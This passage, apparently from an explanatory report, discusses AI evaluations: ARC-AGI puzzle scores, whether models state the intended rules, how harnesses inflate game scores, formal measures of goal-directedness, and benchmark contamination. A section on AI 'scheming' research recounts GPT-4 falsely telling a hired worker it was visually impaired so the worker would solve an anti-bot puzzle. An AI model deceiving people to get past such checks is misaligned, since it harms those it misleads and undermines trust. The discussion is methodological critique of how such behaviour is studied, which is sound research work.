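Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough". Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private, and three other teams also passed the competition's target of 85%.

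Comparisons between AI systems and people depend on which people are tested and which puzzles are used. People averaged 64% on a public and somewhat easier set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but two testers scored 97% and 98% on a private set. Between two and ten untrained people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that some people can solve each puzzle, but it doesn't show that a typical person could solve them all.

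### What small models reveal about the test

Faisal also reports that a model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard with only 76 million weights, compared with the billions in a large language model. Claude Opus 4.5 had done about as well a year earlier on a different set of the puzzles.

Even smaller systems can solve many of the easier puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3% for an improved version. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches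 for short rules that reproduce the demonstrations, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

Chollet's definition partly favours these small networks, since a network that learns from a few puzzles has had very little experience compared with a language model. But a network that can only transform coloured grids cannot follow an argument or plan a journey. A score of about a third on ARC-AGI-2 therefore doesn't require wide knowledge or a general ability to reason, and the same score is weak evidence that a language model has either. The small networks' success doesn't show what the other two-thirds of the puzzles require, or which kind of reasoning a puzzle calls for. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) makes the second point about networks that treat ARC as an image-processing problem.

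A small model can also have had a lot of training. One of those image-processing networks trained on hundreds of thousands of computer-generated examples as well as the official ones. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends that comparisons state how new the tasks were and how much the solver adapted to them. Without that information, readers can't infer much from a score about efficiency in Chollet's sense.

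ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* measures a different kind of efficiency. It plots scores against the cost of the computing used to solve each task, which doesn't account for the experience the model gained in training. In 2025 the company Poetiq built a harness that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers, raising its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The harness also makes it harder to tell whether the model or the whole system has the ability. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry in which several copies of a language model write and test programs for each puzzle before another process revises their answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

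### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

None of these scores shows which rule a system used, so Beger and colleagues asked models to state it. They chose ConceptARC because each of its puzzles tests one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles, each with three test grids, for a total of 480 tasks.

The researchers gave the tasks to three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids as digits in some runs and as images in others, and in some runs they could write and run Python code. They had one attempt at each task to give an output grid and a rule in words. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the grids as pictures, drew the output and explained their rule.

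One member of the team classified each rule and another checked it. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' concept, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations but used some other pattern, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. When four people independently classified 192 of the rules, two raters agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

The puzzle with the highest and lowest shapes produced all three kinds. Claude, like the person, removed the top and bottom shapes. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong output grid. o3 removed all the smallest shapes, which did not fit the demonstrations.

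### Treating colours as numbers

In another puzzle, the input is a line of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude gave the right answer using a different rule. It found the colour numbers that occurred least often and chose the second lowest of them, or the only one if there was just one.

The lines below are not from ConceptARC, but they show how the two rules can agree and then come apart:

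| Line of cells | Digits given to the model | Middle colour | Answer by Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green, cyan, green, green | 3 3 8 3 3 | cyan | cyan |
| red, yellow, orange | 2 4 7 | yellow | yellow |
| yellow, red, orange | 4 2 7 | red | yellow |

In the first line, only 8 occurs once, so both rules give cyan. In the second, every number occurs once and the second lowest is 4 (yellow), which is also in the middle. A solver who saw only these two lines could tell which rule was intended only by noticing that the digits stand for colours and that their numerical order means nothing. In the third line, red and yellow have changed places, so the middle colour is now red, but Claude's rule still gives yellow.

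o3 made a similar mistake on a puzzle about objects above and below one another. It had to identify the cells of an out-of-place colour, and it picked the colour with the higher number, because that was the right one in both demonstrations.

Other unintended rules did not involve the digits. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the answer depended on which shape was at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. This rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so extra grids of the same design would not have revealed it.

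### Right grids, wrong rules and the reverse

With digits as input and no access to Python, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people, but 31.6% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. With Python, o3 got 75.6% right, and about 27% of those answers came with such a rule. The share was about 7% for people, 28% for Gemini and 19% for Claude.

The pattern reversed when the tasks were presented as images. Even with Python, which let the models use image-processing software, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. The next table gives the results for all three models with Python. The rule figures for the text runs combine the rates that Beger and colleagues report for right and wrong grids.

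| Model | Text: right grids (%) | Text: intended rules (%) | Images: right grids (%) | Images: intended rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

On text versions of the tasks, o3's grid accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than Claude's, but the two found the intended rule equally often. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times without Python, o3 again got more grids right (74.3% to Claude's 61.1%), but the rates for intended rules were 59.9% and 59.0%. Much of o3's lead came from answers that did not rely on the intended abstraction, so grid accuracy alone overstates its advantage in abstraction.

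Many of the failures with images came from misreading the puzzle. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, and such errors affected 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Drawing the answer was a separate difficulty. On text puzzles that required removing stray cells from a picture and reproducing the rest, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%. On counting puzzles, whose answers are often small grids, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. A test of abstraction is not meant to measure how well a model reads or draws a large grid, and in these cases those demands hid some of what the models had worked out.

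### Is the comparison with people fair?

People saw pictures, whereas the models in the text runs received digits. A person given 2 4 7 might also try putting the numbers in order. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that they are examining the common inference from a high score on digits to humanlike abstraction. When o3 got a grid right from an image, 30% of its rules were still unintended or incorrect, about the same as with text, so the digits cannot explain the whole gap. But a model may state a strange rule only because it misread the image, which weakens this evidence.

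Gaps in the human data make the comparison with o3 less certain. The earlier study collected no rules for wrong answers, so the comparison covers only correct answers. Even among these, the researchers could not classify 18.8% of people's rules, some of which were missing or unclear. Excluding the unclassified rules raises people's share of unintended or incorrect rules from about 7% to 8.9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be about 26%, close to o3's 27%. That is unlikely, since people who write unclear explanations have often understood the puzzle, but the true gap could still be smaller than the reported 20 or so percentage points.

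A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the grid. Each model's rule described its own output, right or wrong, in more than 90% of cases. This makes it less likely that the models invented the rules afterwards, although a different internal process could have produced a matching grid. When the models tried the same task three times, all three rules fell into the same category only about 55% of the time. The percentages therefore describe tendencies across many answers, not a fixed method that a model uses for a particular puzzle.

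The label "unintended" covers rules of very different quality. For one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether the empty cells next to a shape's cells connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for the concept of containment, but connecting to the edge without crossing a boundary is very nearly what "outside" means on a grid, and the rule would probably work for many other shapes. It looks like a general procedure, though different from a person's. Claude's rule, which sorts colours by number, is a shortcut that fails as soon as two colours change places, so only Claude's rule counts against a general ability. The 27% is therefore a better measure of how often o3's reasoning differed from the designers' than of how often it would have failed on new grids.

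All three models are also old and far behind the systems that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so o3's rate of using unintended rules may not apply to GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 might use them less often, because harder puzzles combine several steps and may leave less room for accidental patterns. Finding out would require scoring its rules as well as its grids.

### A larger and newer set of puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, and each puzzle has only three test grids, so a shortcut may happen to work on all of them. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *ConceptARC at Scale* with a program that generates new puzzles from three components. A layout arranges the objects, a selector picks some of them, and an action changes the ones picked. In one layout, red cells surround a hollow yellow rectangle. Selecting the objects inside the rectangle and turning them green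 makes a puzzle about inside and outside. If the selector instead picks objects above another object, the same action makes a puzzle about above and below.

The resulting set, ConceptARC-100, has 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, or 1,600 in all. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids. The researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were ambiguous or inconsistent. They then asked an independent person which concept each puzzle tested, and that person chose the intended one 96.75% of the time.

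The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.17%. With an independent 63.48% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of the puzzles (0.6348¹⁰), compared with about 63% if it had either fully mastered or completely missed each rule. The actual figure is between these, so the model seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and only a partial or unreliable one for many others.

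A solver can also fail the stricter standard because of slips. One who knows the rule but draws one grid in ten wrongly would complete all ten only about 35% of the time. People make such slips too, so 23.17% is hard to interpret without human scores under the same standard. Mistakes in the puzzles are a less likely explanation for the failures, because in 68.88% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

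Accuracy varied widely by concept. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.27% on puzzles about centres but 36.27% on "same and different" and 33.30% on counting. In the original ConceptARC, o3 did best relative to people on counting. These results come from different models, but the answer formats also differ. The answer to an original puzzle is usually a separate bar that shows the count, while the answer to a new one is the input grid with coloured bars or stripes over it. A low score on "counting" may therefore reflect trouble with an unusual way of writing down a number.

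Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small image-processing network from scratch. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got 17.59% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77.4% right and completed all ten grids for 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models. By Chollet's definition, this improvement is not an increase in intelligence, because the network needed eight times as many examples of each rule. The language models had only three examples of each rule, but they could also use what they had learned in training. Comparing their scores with the network's requires deciding how to count that earlier experience.

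### How the models group the puzzles internally

To see how models represent the puzzles, researchers in the same study recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the third demonstration, as a long list of numbers for each puzzle. They then measured how often two puzzles with the same label had more similar activity than two with different labels. A result of 50% would mean the label made no difference.

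In the early layers of the network, puzzles with similar layouts tended to be close together. In later layers, actions such as recolouring, removing or moving objects mattered most. At the layer where the effect peaked, the results were 73.4% for actions, 64.5% for the intended concepts, 62.5% for layouts and 57.7% for selectors. Among puzzles that looked alike, the result for actions fell only to 71.6%, so visual similarity does not explain most of the effect.

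The puzzles about "inside" and "above" in the earlier example both turn objects green. A model that groups them together represents the recolouring more distinctly than the spatial relation that determines which objects change. This resembles Beger and colleagues' finding that models often miss the intended concept. However, recolouring is also an abstraction, since it covers puzzles with very different grids, and people might group the puzzles by action too. Weak grouping by concept also does not show that the model lacks the concept, as Qwen3.5-27B still solved 58% of the grids about inside and outside.

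Strong grouping does not show ability either. The small network trained on three demonstrations grouped the puzzles by action more clearly than Qwen3.5-27B did, at 86.2%, but it solved all ten grids for only 2% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest intervening by shifting a model's activity towards the group for, say, removing objects, to see whether the model starts removing them.

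### Overfitting to the format

A system overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not carry over to new cases. ARC Prize keeps its final test puzzles private so that nobody can memorise them. But Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can also overfit to a type of puzzle if it trains on many public puzzles that are similar enough to the private ones. They think this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they cannot tell whether developers intended it.

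Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, matching the standard ARC colours for those digits. It could hardly have guessed this, so its training must have included a good deal of material about ARC. The researchers say they cannot measure how much this material helped.

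Beger and colleagues tried to measure part of it by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?. The puzzles stayed the same, and a solver who treated the digits as arbitrary labels should have done equally well. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version:

| Public puzzles | Digits (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 and 80.8 | 63.2 and 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 and 23.5 | 16.8 and 13.5 |

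The drop of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 suggests that the model's success depended partly on the usual digits. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and rows of punctuation may be harder for models to read than rows of digits, which could explain part of the drop. Even with symbols in place of digits, the model solved nearly two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so most of its success did not require the usual digits.

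The winning entry of 2026 scored 91.25% on a private test set, so it is unlikely to have recalled particular answers. It must have found rules that worked on grids it had not seen. But after seven years of public puzzles, generated practice material and published solutions, a system can already know the format and many of the usual transformations, which is the kind of experience Chollet wanted to limit. The score is good evidence of skill at ARC puzzles but much weaker evidence of efficient learning in unfamiliar areas. ARC Prize has since switched to interactive games for ARC-AGI-3.

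## Unfamiliar games and other tests of agency

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no demonstrations and no explanation of what counts as winning, so a player has to act before it can work out how to play. A good score could therefore be evidence of agency as well as abstraction, but how strong that evidence is depends on what agency requires.

### What would count as evidence of agency

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do: calculating from its physical make-up, relying on what its designer built it to do, and assuming that it will do whatever serves its desires given its beliefs. An opponent can often predict a chess computer's next move well by assuming that it wants to win and can see the board, whereas nobody predicts the move from the computer's voltages. Dennett calls this third method the intentional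 stance, and he holds that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires. On this view, the best evidence that a system is an agent is that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour in new situations, especially where simpler methods fail.

Other accounts require an internal goal, a state inside the system that represents an outcome and helps to cause the actions that lead to it. Water flowing downhill gets round obstacles and reaches the sea, but nothing in the water represents the sea. On these accounts, good play in a game is indirect evidence of agency. More direct evidence would come from finding the state that represents the goal, changing it and seeing the system pursue a different outcome.

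Graded accounts treat agency as a matter of degree, with no single threshold. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) describes a system's agency as a profile with several dimensions: how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it acts for reasons. A game could therefore provide a good deal of evidence about a system's planning but almost none about its autonomy.

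### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, describes the games and how the foundation's staff built them. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

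The designers wanted prior knowledge to be of little use. They avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also kept the games' informal names secret because a name might hint at the goal. Every level after the first had to remain unsolved when a program pressed keys at random for a million steps.

The games test four abilities, illustrated here with an invented example. A player presses some keys and sees that they slide a block until it hits a wall (exploration). After a few more moves, the player works out that crossing a striped patch turns the block red (modelling). The player notices a red outline in one corner and guesses that the block should end up there, coloured red (goal-setting). The player then finds a route that crosses the patch and stops at the outline, and moves the block along it (planning and execution). Together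 these abilities come close to agency in the working sense of using a world model to pursue goals.

Goal-setting is the least convincing of the four. The report describes it as identifying desirable outcomes without instructions, but the standard prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," so the model starts with a goal and must discover what winning involves. Success is good evidence that a system can work out what someone else wants, but much weaker evidence that it has goals of its own.

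### Counting actions

A score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by their number of actions and took a performer near the middle as the baseline. If that person used *h* actions and the system uses *a*, the system's score for the level is

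(h ÷ a)².

A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A cap prevents a lucky or unexpected solution from earning much more than full marks. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Thinking, running code and other steps that leave the game unchanged don't count as actions, so the score depends on how many actions a system takes but not on how much computation it uses.

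The same score can describe very different play:

| Play in a five-level game | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Finishes every level with the baseline number of actions | 100 |
| Finishes the first three levels with the baseline number, then gets stuck | 40 |
| Finishes every level with twice the baseline number | 25 |
| Finishes only the first level with the baseline number | 6.7 |
| Finishes every level with five times the baseline number | 4 |

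The Foundation stops a system after it takes about five times as many actions on a level as a human. A system that completed every level that slowly would still score about 4%, so a system that scores below 1% must have failed most of the levels.

The claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two out of ten people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play on the public games that the average tester would score 48%.

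### From under 1% to 100%

When the Foundation launched the games in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In an earlier trial with three hidden games, a small neural network had scored 12.58%. It learned which actions were likely to change the picture and then searched through as many possibilities as it could. The two scores are not directly comparable because the trial used different games. Still, the network's result shows that a system can make some progress without doing much that resembles choosing a goal.

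Newer models still scored below 1% in May. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the analysis covered 160 runs and traced the low scores to recurring reasoning mistakes.

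OpenAI's staff read that analysis and looked at the runs of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in July. They concluded that much of its confusion came from the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

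OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the reasoning and summarized the record when it grew too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and the public games are easier than the private ones. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

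By September, ARC Prize was testing models with two types of harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long records. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model scored 62.7% on private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

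The December figures in the next table come from Faisal, except Claude's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's list of results. That list does not name the harness, but its figures for the other two December models match their adapter runs, so Claude's figure probably comes from an adapter run too.

| Model | Games | Standard harness (%) | Reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | 13.3 | 38.3 |
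| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Private | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | Private | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | Private | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Private | 70.3 | 100 |

Carbon, another version of Gemini 4, scored 99.09%. The harness affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude leads with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

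Some models that did well on the earlier grid puzzles did poorly on these games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.81%. Some of that difference may come from the harness, but these models were evidently much better at inferring rules from demonstrations than at gathering the evidence themselves.

### The model or the model with its harness

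Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the software around GPT-6 Astra produced its near-perfect score. Her evidence includes a run with the adapter in which the testers set the model's reasoning effort to "none". The model still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort and the standard harness.

The widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes two harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, and the main thing that changed is the model. The adapter alone could not have produced the 99.9% score, because GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, on easier games.

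The run without reasoning effort is weaker evidence about the value of reasoning than it seems. With the adapter, the scores from medium to maximum effort were all between 98.4% and 99.9%, so extra reasoning could barely improve them. With the standard harness, where the model had to reconstruct its understanding from notes, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. Reasoning and memory seem to be partial substitutes in these games.

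There is a good case for attributing the agency to the whole system. The model's weights stay fixed, so anything it learns about a game must be stored in text or another record that the harness keeps. Without that record, the model can choose a sensible next move but cannot follow a plan from one move to the next. Pursuing a goal takes time, and here the model and its record persist together as one system.

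The argument for crediting the model is that the adapter contains no information about the games and no strategy for playing them. It only returns the model's own earlier thoughts. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia might need a notebook to finish a jigsaw, but we would still credit the person with solving it.

Other harnesses supply a method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Retrodict, which makes a model check each proposed rule against everything that has already happened before it can take another action. Retrodict scored 99.9% on the public games, but part of the credit for exploring well belongs to its designer, who decided that the model should test its ideas against past evidence. Frieder's competition entry has its agents test ideas in short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. It scored 75.56%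 on the competition's public leaderboard.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of such help generalising badly. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The Foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a high public score can mean little.

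The answer depends on the claim. "GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning preserved can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people" describes the system ARC Prize tested. "GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games" is a claim about the model. The adapter result also supports this second claim, because nothing else in the system could have worked out the rules and goals.

### Whether the early scores hid an ability

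If changing the settings can triple a model's score, the earlier score may have understated what the model could do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher when it no longer had to reconstruct its earlier reasoning, but it is less clear whether reconstructing that reasoning is part of the ability being tested. Remembering a plan seems separate from being able to form one, and people in the human tests kept their memories from move to move. But the standard harness lets a model write notes, and deciding what will be worth knowing later is arguably part of acting sensibly over time. Without preserved reasoning, Claude Fable 5.2 lost about 16 points and Gemini 4 Argon lost about 48, which suggests that models differ in this skill or in how much they have practised it.

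The lower score clearly understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, although even 38.3% was below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. The evidence is mixed on whether the models that scored under 1% in the spring were also underestimated. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game, which shows that it could play that game well with suitable help, but the help included letting it write code to search and process its past observations. It still failed another game, so there is no evidence of hidden ability there.

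Perception may have been a further obstacle. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that trouble reading the grids did not hold models back, since Claude did well in the same format with the right harness. That inference is weak, because code that processes the grids could have identified many of the objects for Claude. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), by contrast, attributes success in the games more to perception than to planning. If that is right, a low score reveals little about whether a system can choose and pursue a goal, because a player who cannot make out the objects has no chance to do either.

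### What the high scores support

GPT-6 Astra played private games designed to differ from the public ones. It solved them with few wasted actions, whereas blind search would have used far more. This is strong evidence that it can learn the rules and goals of small, turn-based grid games.

It is uncertain how far the capacity extends beyond such games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on many computer-generated games of the same general type. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this happened in the six months before GPT-6 Astra appeared. The games are also short and self-contained, and every one has a solution.

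ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. In one game, it recorded the direction of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, then noted what each control did. Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, finds this impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

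On Dennett's account, the games would be good evidence of agency, because anyone who knows a level's goal can predict roughly where the model will go. On accounts that require an internal goal, it matters whether the written rules and plans guide the moves. The comparison between harnesses provides a little evidence on this. Removing the preserved reasoning changed how the model played, so something in that reasoning was affecting its actions. A better test would change only the goal stated in the model's notes and check whether the model pursued the new goal.

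### Measuring goal-directedness

Game scores reflect both a system's ability and how consistently it pursues the goal, and several researchers have tried to measure that consistency directly. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a formula for how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

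To make the prediction, they imagine a range of players who pursue the goal with different degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible. They pick the imagined player that best predicts the real system's choices. For a single choice among *n* options, the measure is

average of log₂ q − log₂(1/n),

where *q* is the probability that the imagined player gives to the option the system actually chose. Suppose a mouse can see which of two tunnels contains cheese. If it always takes that tunnel, the best imagined player does the same, *q* is 1 and the measure is 1 bit. If the mouse takes it 80% of the time, the measure is 0.28 bits, and if it takes it half the time, the measure is zero. A mouse that always finds the cheese among four tunnels scores 2 bits, because pursuit of the goal then explains a less likely pattern of behaviour.

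The measure is also zero if the system's choices have no effect on the goal, which excludes a spectator who only hopes for an outcome. But applying it requires a list of possible goals and a causal model of the situation. This is practical in a small simulated world, but nobody has a complete list of the goals or available actions for an assistant that answers email and writes software.

Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask instead how fully a model uses the abilities it has. In one type of task, the model must measure some blocks with an unreliable instrument and build a tall tower. The researchers first test the separate skills, such as measuring and stacking, and calculate how well a model with those skills could do if it applied them fully. Goal-directedness is then

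(actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (result its skills allow − result of random choices).

For example, if random choices produce a 10 cm tower, and a model with the skills to build a 20 cm tower builds one of 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. A weaker model that builds a 14 cm tower, the tallest its skills allow, scores 1. This measure separates a model's skills from how fully it uses them to pursue the goal, while an ARC-AGI-3 score combines the two.

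Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested fell short of full goal-directedness, for instance by taking too few measurements. A model's level was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging it to try harder made only a moderate difference. The shortfall could come from a missing skill rather than a lack of persistence, since a model might do each step well by itself but lose track when it has to combine them. The goal came from the prompt, so the results concern how diligently models pursue goals that people give them.

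An AI system can make a wrong move because it pursues its goal weakly or because it has a mistaken picture of its surroundings, and its behaviour alone often cannot show which. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model that moves through a simple grid towards a target. The researchers compared its routes with the best possible ones and also tried to read its position and the target's from its internal activity. They found a rough map in that activity, and the model's moves broadly agreed with it. Some moves that looked aimless on the real grid could therefore be sensible on the model's inaccurate map. This agreement is a correlation, so the model may not have used the map to choose its moves.

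### Whether goal-directedness is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard examine attempts to find goals in behaviour and in internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner bumps around a room and stops under a table. It did badly if its goal was a clean floor, but perfectly if its goal was to follow exactly that path and stop there. Every possible sequence of actions is ideal for some goal, so an observer who allows any goal will find that everything is perfectly goal-directed. Restricting the allowed goals requires a choice, and a different choice may give a different answer. Looking inside the machine does not remove the choice, because someone must still decide which internal states count as a goal.

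One reply is that goals should predict new behaviour. "Clean the floor" predicts what the vacuum cleaner will do after someone moves the table, which an experimenter can test, whereas "follow exactly that path" only fits what it has already done. In ARC-AGI-3, if the designers moved a wall, a system that had discovered the level's goal should take a new route, while one that had memorised a sequence of moves would run into the wall.

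Another reply accepts that the measurement is relative to a choice of goals but denies that this makes it subjective. A passenger walking along a train has different speeds relative to the carriage and the track, and both are matters of fact. Similarly, once researchers have chosen a goal and a range of situations, how well that goal predicts a system's behaviour does not depend on anyone's opinion.

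These replies defend specific claims, such as that one model pursues the target in a certain set of grids more consistently than another. They are a weaker defense of the claim that a system has a certain amount of goal-directedness overall, because there is no neutral list of goals and situations to calculate it from. They also won't satisfy someone who thinks that a real goal must belong to the system itself and not to an observer's description.

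### A warning from ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare current research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think researchers in both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

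The chimpanzee Washoe, who had learned some sign language, once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have been making a new compound word, as her admirers thought, or she may have signed "water" because she saw water and then "bird" because she saw a bird. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how often she produced meaningless combinations. When Herbert Terrace and his colleagues studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, they found that Nim's signs often followed his teachers' signs, so much of his apparent conversation was imitation or prompting.

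Similar stories circulate about AI. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, during a safety test, had told a hired worker that it had a visual impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. GPT-4 may have deliberately deceived the worker in pursuit of a goal. Readers cannot tell from the story alone how many attempts went differently, how much the testers had guided the model, or whether it would have said the same thing when nothing depended on the answer.

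If a prompt tells a model to achieve its goal at any cost and the model then behaves ruthlessly, researchers should run the same test without that instruction as a control. They should also change the goal, or remove the reason to deceive, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. These comparisons are far easier with a model than with a chimpanzee, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point.

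One well-documented anecdote can show that a behaviour is possible, and a developer may have good reason to guard against something that happens once in ten thousand runs. But an anecdote is a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs or what causes it. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for the hub and its mechanisms is an anecdote, whereas its score comes from every private game in the test set. To find out whether such notes matter, researchers could give the model its own notes on the game in some runs and equally long notes from an unrelated game in others. If only the notes on the game reduced the number of actions the model needed, the difference would have to come from what they recorded.

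## Overlap between tests and training data

Most benchmarks are public, though ARC Prize keeps its final puzzles and games private. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so it is hard to keep test material out of the training data. The effect of this contamination on a score depends on what material was included, how often it appeared and how late in training.

### Forms of contamination

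MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, includes a task that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, which would turn [1, [2, [3, 4]]] into [1, 2, 3, 4]. A model could have prepared for this task in several ways:

- It may have trained on an exact copy of the task, perhaps with the answer.
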